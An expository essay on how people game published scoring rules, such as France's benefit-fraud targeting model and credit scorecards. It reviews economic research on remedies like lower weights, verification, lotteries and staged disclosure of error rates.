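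Fear of gaming is a weak reason to withhold a retired formula, because a fraudster would do better to study the new one, which is on the agency's website. The old formula matters mainly to the court and to people who want to know why inspectors came to their door.

Cnaf published its new model without giving up accuracy. According to minutes from Cnaf (2025), the new 17-variable model beat the 2018 version in tests between April and July 2025, both in finding files with large overpayments and in the average amount found. These tests preceded publication, so they can't show whether the model will remain accurate now that people can study it. If the agency's old warning was right, checks on high-scoring files should gradually find fewer overpayments.

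Gaming this score may be harder than hiding a television. The variables cover the household, its income, its benefits and changes to its file, and a false answer about most of these is already benefit fraud. The agency also now fills in much of the income information itself, and Cnaf (2026) reports that people confirm 96% of declarations without asking for a correction. Changes to the file are a more likely weak point. If reporting a change raises a household's score, a parent who knows this has a reason to delay reporting a new job or partner.

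Publishing the model has also made it easier to argue about whom it targets. In the passage that La Quadrature du Net quotes, the agency told the court that its targeting falls more on low-income households than on better-off ones, but less on those with no income. So the risk of a check seems, on average, to rise with income and then fall, peaking among people who are far from rich. The group calls this discrimination. The agency replies that its criteria are the same facts it needs to calculate benefits, and that choosing files at random or by the size of the payment would burden other people instead.

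In January 2026 the trade union federation Solidaires published a statement in which the coalition welcomed the release of the code but said transparency alone was not enough. The coalition cited a 2025 internal study that it said acknowledged the discriminatory effects. The agency disputes that the study is reliable enough to prove them. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by France's public rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, criticises benefit agencies more generally for poorly justifying the unequal treatment that targeting algorithms produce and for poorly evaluating their effects on the people targeted.

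## How can a rule stay open and monotone but become harder to game?

When Colombia replaced its first poverty score, it made the new formula secret. An institution that wants to keep its rule open has to change something else, such as the weights, the way it measures people, or what a higher score gets them.

### Give less weight to what is cheap to change

Suppose a lender gives 2 points for each open account and 3 for each year of on-time payment. An account costs €100, so someone willing to spend €600 on getting a loan can open six accounts and gain 12 points. If the lender gives only 1 point per account, the same €600 buys 6 points. The lender then has to raise its cut-off by 6 points instead of 12 to keep out undeserving applicants, so fewer deserving people have to open accounts to be accepted.

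Accounts are still the cheapest source of points, at €100 a point compared with €150 for on-time payment. If each account earned only half a point, a point from accounts would cost €200, and people who wanted to raise their scores would do better to pay their bills on time.

The lower weight also discards information. Suppose the original weights best predicted repayment. A borrower with eight years of on-time payment and three accounts scored 30, and so did one with four years and nine accounts. With 1 point per account, they score 27 and 21. The lender now underrates the second borrower, even if he opened all nine accounts because he needed them.

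The best weight has to balance these two errors. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) describe a person's recorded feature as

x = η + mβγ

where η is its natural level, which the decision-maker wants to know, β is the weight on the feature, γ is the person's ability to game, and m measures how easily everyone can change the feature. The decision, such as the size of a loan, is βx plus a fixed amount. Suppose m = 1, and natural levels and gaming ability vary equally and independently. If the fixed amount corrects for the average rise in x, the average squared error, as a share of the natural variation between people, is

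(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between people, and the second is the error from the false differences that gaming creates.

| Weight β | How the decision-maker arrives at it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fits data from before anyone gamed | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Anticipates how people will respond | 0.29 |
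| 0 | Ignores the feature | 1.00 |

Once people game the rule, the weight that predicted perfectly beforehand does no better than ignoring the feature. Re-estimating it removes most of the damage but still leaves the weight too high, at 0.68. That value fits the current data best, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit but already reduces gaming.

The best weight in this model is always positive, so the rule stays monotone, but the weight isn't always below 1. If people with low natural levels are the most inclined to game, mild gaming narrows the real differences between people, and a weight above 1 can restore them.

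A lender with a cut-off can't apply the result by shrinking all its weights equally, because it would have to lower the cut-off in proportion and its decisions would stay the same. It has to move weight from accounts to features that are harder to change, as the estimator in the Kenyan experiment did.

A decision-maker who adopts a lower weight must resist raising it. Once the weight is set at 0.59, people game less, so a fresh analysis of the data gives a weight of 0.74. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses information is at a disadvantage to its competitors. They therefore expect a competitive market to end up at 0.68 and suggest that a government might have to intervene to do better.

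A credit bureau may find it easier than a lender to keep the weight low on a feature that people can game, such as their number of accounts. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, models a bureau that sees all the features but gives the lender only a score. The lender can't restore the weight on accounts because it doesn't know how many an applicant has. The bureau gives some features too little weight and others too much, so that the score is right on average and the lender has no reason to adjust it. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) likewise finds that in several settings a score is the best way to screen people who can manipulate evidence, with a third party free to make the final decision.

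The gain from such a score may be tiny. In one of Ball's examples, two features are equally informative, but people differ twice as much in their ability to distort the second. A lender that saw both would settle on weights of about 0.338 and 0.285. The bureau's best weights are about 0.350 and 0.273, which reduce the average squared error by only 0.15%. A bank that holds an applicant's accounts sees some of the features directly, so it can partly undo the bureau's weighting.

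### Verify the feature, or measure it for longer

Anna reached the cut-off because the lender looked at her savings on a single day. If it used her average balance over the past year, borrowing €2,500 for a day would raise that average by only about €7. To raise it by €2,500, she would have to borrow the money for the whole year. That would cost her €250 at 10% interest, compared with about 70 cents for one day.

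Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. Almost anyone can volunteer for ten hours, perhaps to impress a college or to complete a court sentence, so ten hours is weak evidence of devotion. Few people would volunteer ten hours a week for five years, or 2,600 hours, just to get the job, so the longer record is both a better proxy and harder to game.

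Collecting a feature from someone other than the person it describes can also prevent false reports, as outside marking did for New York's school exams. But the source must have no stake in the result, and Colombia's municipalities had one.

Asking for more facts is a poor substitute for checking them. Björkegren and colleagues cite research by Niehaus and others, which found that when corruptible officials run a benefit programme, adding indicators of poverty can make targeting worse because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

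An agency that can't check everyone can check a sample, but then it needs heavy penalties. Suppose a false statement gets an applicant a loan worth €600 to her, and the lender checks one application in ten. If the lender refuses and fines everyone it catches, lying pays on average unless the fine is more than €5,400. If it checks one in four, a fine of just over €1,800 is enough. People who made honest mistakes could face the same fines.

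Verification is hardest on people whose merits are real but poorly documented. Carla's savings at a foreign bank would not count until they had been in a local account for months, and a recent immigrant might have no local records at all. Third parties make mistakes, so people need to see what their bank or employer has reported about them. Verification also does not stop real changes made only to improve a score, such as the American law schools' scholarship policies.

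### Soften the cut-off

A sharp cut-off makes the last point worth as much as the whole loan. Suppose the lender instead offers a credit limit that rises steadily over 20 points, and the full limit is worth €600 to an applicant. Each point is then worth €30, so it isn't worthwhile for the applicant to open accounts to raise the score if doing so costs €50 a point.

But someone who can get points for €20 each will now buy them wherever she starts on the scale, and keep buying until she reaches the top. Under the sharp cut-off, she would have bought points only if she was no more than 30 short, and only enough to reach it. Grading therefore helps only if a point costs most people more than it brings them. It also gives some reliable borrowers less than they need and some unreliable ones more than they can repay.

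A college can make an applicant's chance of admission rise gradually with her score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies rules of this kind. In one example, scores run from 1 to 100, everyone with at least 50 is qualified, and gaining each extra point takes effort equal to a third of the value of acceptance. A cut-off of 52 admits everyone who is qualified and no one else. Someone with 49 would need three points, and the effort would cancel out everything she stood to gain, so she doesn't try. But qualified people with 50 or 51 have to put in effort to raise their scores before they can get in.

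If the college uses a lottery in which each point adds at most a third to the chance of acceptance, an extra point is worth no more than it costs, so nobody has a reason to buy one.

| Original score | Qualified? | With a cut-off of 52 | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | No | Refused | No chance |
| 49 | No | Refused | 1 in 3 |
| 50 | Yes | Accepted after spending 2/3 of the value of a place | 2 in 3 |
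| 51 | Yes | Accepted after spending 1/3 of the value of a place | Certain |

With one person at each score, qualified applicants spend the full value of one place under the cut-off. Under the lottery they spend nothing, but the college makes two thirds of a mistake on average. Braverman and Garg measure efficiency as accuracy minus what qualified people spend, so the lottery is more efficient here if a mistake is no worse than losing the value of one place. They prove that when the costs of moving between features are fairly simple, the most efficient rule always gives people no reason to change their true features. The odds of admission in this lottery never fall as the score rises, so the college can publish a rule that is still monotone.

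The institution may struggle to stick to the lottery. Once nobody is gaming, it could make fewer mistakes by accepting all applicants who score 50 or more and only those applicants, and applicants who expect it to do so will start gaming again. An applicant's overall chance of acceptance also rises when several institutions run lotteries. Someone with a one-in-three chance at each of three colleges has a 70% chance of getting into at least one, so the colleges would have to coordinate their odds.

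The main objection to a lottery is that it treats identical people differently, which, as Braverman and Garg note, the law may forbid. If two applicants both have 50 points and only one gets in, the college can't point to anything about the rejected applicant that explains the decision. She can't show that it was wrong, because it wasn't based on a judgement about her.

Defenders of the lottery can reply that a cut-off also separates people who are practically identical, and that luck already plays a part in any exam. This is a good defence of drawing lots among people whose scores don't meaningfully distinguish them, but it is weaker here, because one time in nine the lottery would admit the unqualified applicant with 49 points and turn away the qualified one with 50.

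People also need to be able to check the draw, or they can hardly contest its result. New York City uses random numbers to help assign pupils to schools but, according to Cofone and Strandburg, doesn't disclose the process to parents.

A college could instead draw the rule itself at random and announce it before anyone responds. Everyone who applied under that rule would get the same decision for the same features. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) compare drawing the rule before and after each applicant responds, when applicants arrive one at a time in whatever order causes the most mistakes. If the decision-maker draws the rule first and shows it to the applicant, its average error can approach that of the best fixed rule. If it draws the rule only after the applicant has responded, it may make several times as many mistakes as the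 best fixed rule. Drawing early protects the decision-maker from an unlucky sequence of applicants, but each applicant can still game the rule she sees.

Random scores help less when decisions already vary by degree. In Ball's model, where the decision can be any number, random linear scores do no better than fixed ones. A lender that can vary the size of its loans therefore has little reason to randomize its scores.

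Braverman and Garg also consider blurring the features, for example by limiting what the institution may see. In examples they constructed, blurring makes decisions more accurate and removes a disadvantage for a minority for whom gaming is harder or easier than for the majority. The institution can't easily undo the blurring, because it never has the precise figures. But an applicant with a blurred record would find it harder to prove an error.

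### Let the score turn down

The lender could also drop the monotonicity constraint for features that are easy to inflate. Ball notes that when the errors in different features are correlated, the most accurate score may give one feature a negative weight to cancel the error in another.

Suppose a lender knows an applicant's savings today and her average over the past year. A high balance today with a low average looks like borrowed money, so the lender gives 2 points for every €250 of the average and subtracts 1 point for every €250 of today's balance. Anna, Ben and Carla each started with €1,250 and now have €3,750. The table shows roughly how their points change under three rules.

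| | 1 point per €250 today | 1 point per €250 of the yearly average | Twice the average, minus today's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who borrowed for a day | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Ben, who saved for ten months | +10 | +5 | −1 |
| Carla, who moved her own money | +10 | 0 | −10 |

The last rule penalizes Anna, but it also takes a point from Ben for ten months of thrift and scores Carla as a fraud. The rule in the middle column in practice stops Anna just as well, stays monotone, and rewards Ben. Before letting a score start to fall as a feature increases, a lender should therefore try measuring the feature better or leaving it out, since a rule that gives a feature no weight is still monotone.

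Dropping the constraint also removes safe recourse, because saving more or correcting an under-reported balance could lower a score. Carla would have a reason to hide her transfer. If the lender published the rule, Anna would know not to borrow, but other people would look for the highest-scoring combination, as basketball teams look for the best place to finish.

### Four conditions for serious gaming

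An institution may decide that some details are still too risky to publish. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing a detail can seriously increase gaming only if four conditions all hold.

1. The proxy is loose enough for people to look more deserving than they are.
2. The detail concerns a feature that people can change enough to improve their chances.
3. The change is worth what it costs them.
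4. The change neither makes them more eligible nor gives a truer picture of how eligible they already were.

On the small loan scorecard, savings on the day of application meet all four conditions for someone like Anna. Missed payments fail the second, because nobody can undo them. Paying on time from now on fails the fourth if it makes a person a better risk, and so does Carla's transfer. The lender can therefore publish how it treats payments without much worry. It can also publish what its model predicts and which data it was trained on, since applicants control neither.

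Gaming requires all four conditions, so a lender can prevent it by removing any one of them. Lower weights and graded outcomes can make changing a feature not worthwhile for an applicant. Verification can keep applicants from manipulating the feature, and a longer record can make it a closer proxy for what the lender wants to measure.

Cofone and Strandburg add that an accurate rule is rarely easy to game, because it is usually hard to have the features it uses without the quality they indicate. One exception they mention is a hideout that only gang members use. Being seen there is an excellent sign of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves. A rule that is wrong most of the time has little accuracy to lose. The hard cases are rules between these extremes, probably including most credit scores. Cofone and Strandburg concede that for some of these, a secret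 rule may be the best a society can do.

### Using errors to decide what to disclose

An institution that wants secrecy has reason to exaggerate the risk of gaming, and secrecy can also hide careless design or bias. In their 2026 paper, Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose that the institution first publish how often it gives people a good decision they don't deserve, how often it refuses people who deserve one, and how both error rates differ between groups. Nobody can use these figures to raise a score.

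If one group suffers far more errors, or one kind of error is much more common than the other, the law would presume that the institution must disclose more. The institution could rebut the presumption with a good reason. A food-aid agency, for example, might prefer to feed some families who don't qualify than to turn away hungry ones. An institution without a good reason would have to reveal more, in stages.

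Overall accuracy can hide such a pattern. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, a rule is 90% accurate overall, but 97% accurate for one group and only 65% accurate for another. The second group must therefore make up about 22% of the people scored.

The errors can also show whether an agency sincerely fears gaming. An agency that already approves many undeserving people, and has done little about it, is less convincing when it says it must keep its rule secret to avoid approving a few more.

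A lender would have trouble producing these figures, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating the errors from test data or from a closer review of a sample of cases, and treating a failure to provide any estimate as a warning sign. The estimates would also need regular updating, because data collected before the rule is published can't reflect the gaming that publication causes.

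The proposal also divides disclosure by audience. The public would get the error rates, the purpose of the rule and a description of the data. An independent auditor or a specialist agency could examine the weights and code in confidence, and a court could order their release to the lawyers and experts in a case. Somebody outside the institution would still check the gameable details, but applicants would not see them. Cofone and Strandburg admit that these intermediaries may have interests of their own. For example, an auditor paid by the lender may want to keep the contract.

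### What an auditor cannot know

The strongest objection to this arrangement is that auditing the rule doesn't let a refused applicant check the decision in her own case. An auditor may find that a lender's model is accurate and treats men and women equally, but that doesn't help a woman if a clerk entered her €12,500 in savings as €1,250. The auditor has no reason to suspect the figure, and the woman, who would recognise the error at once, never sees it. Cofone and Strandburg themselves quote the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who write that people can't correct wrong decisions if they can't see the data, reasoning or inferences behind them.

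A loan applicant needs at least her own recorded features, the direction in which each one counts, and the points each one earned or lost her. With a monotone rule, this is enough to see which errors are worth disputing. To find out whether a correction would get her the loan, she also needs the cut-off and the points the correct figure would have earned her.

Giving everyone that much makes it hard to keep the formula secret from applicants, because they can compare their results. Secrecy will last longer for separate checks that earn nobody any points, such as a lender's methods for spotting forged bank statements. Even then, someone who is wrongly flagged needs to know that it happened and have a person look at her case. SCHUFA avoids the problem for its main score by publishing the full formula, but not for the other scores it sells.

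### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | Gaming | Accuracy | Fairness | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower weights on cheap features | Falls, but rarely to zero | Better once people respond, though some real information is lost | Underrates people whose merits show mainly in those features | Unchanged |
| Verified or longer records | Falls sharply where people could fake the record | Usually better | Harder on newcomers and people with few records | Good if people can see and correct the records |
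| Graded outcomes | Falls if points cost more than they bring | Fewer all-or-nothing errors, more small ones | Treats identical people alike | Unchanged |
| Lottery | Can fall to zero if the odds rise slowly | Adds chance errors | Treats identical people differently | Weak, since a loser can dispute only the draw |
| Score that can turn down | Falls until people find the best combination | May improve | Can penalise honest savers | Weak, since advice and corrections can backfire |
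| Disclosure by degrees | Falls while the details stay secret | Depends on the rule | Reveals gaps between groups | Weak unless people also see their own data and points |

The lender should first change how the small loan scorecard measures savings. Scoring the average balance over a year, as reported by the bank, would stop applicants from inflating their savings with one-day loans, without hiding anything from them. The lender should also accept verified statements from foreign banks, so that people like Carla don't have to wait a year for their savings to count.
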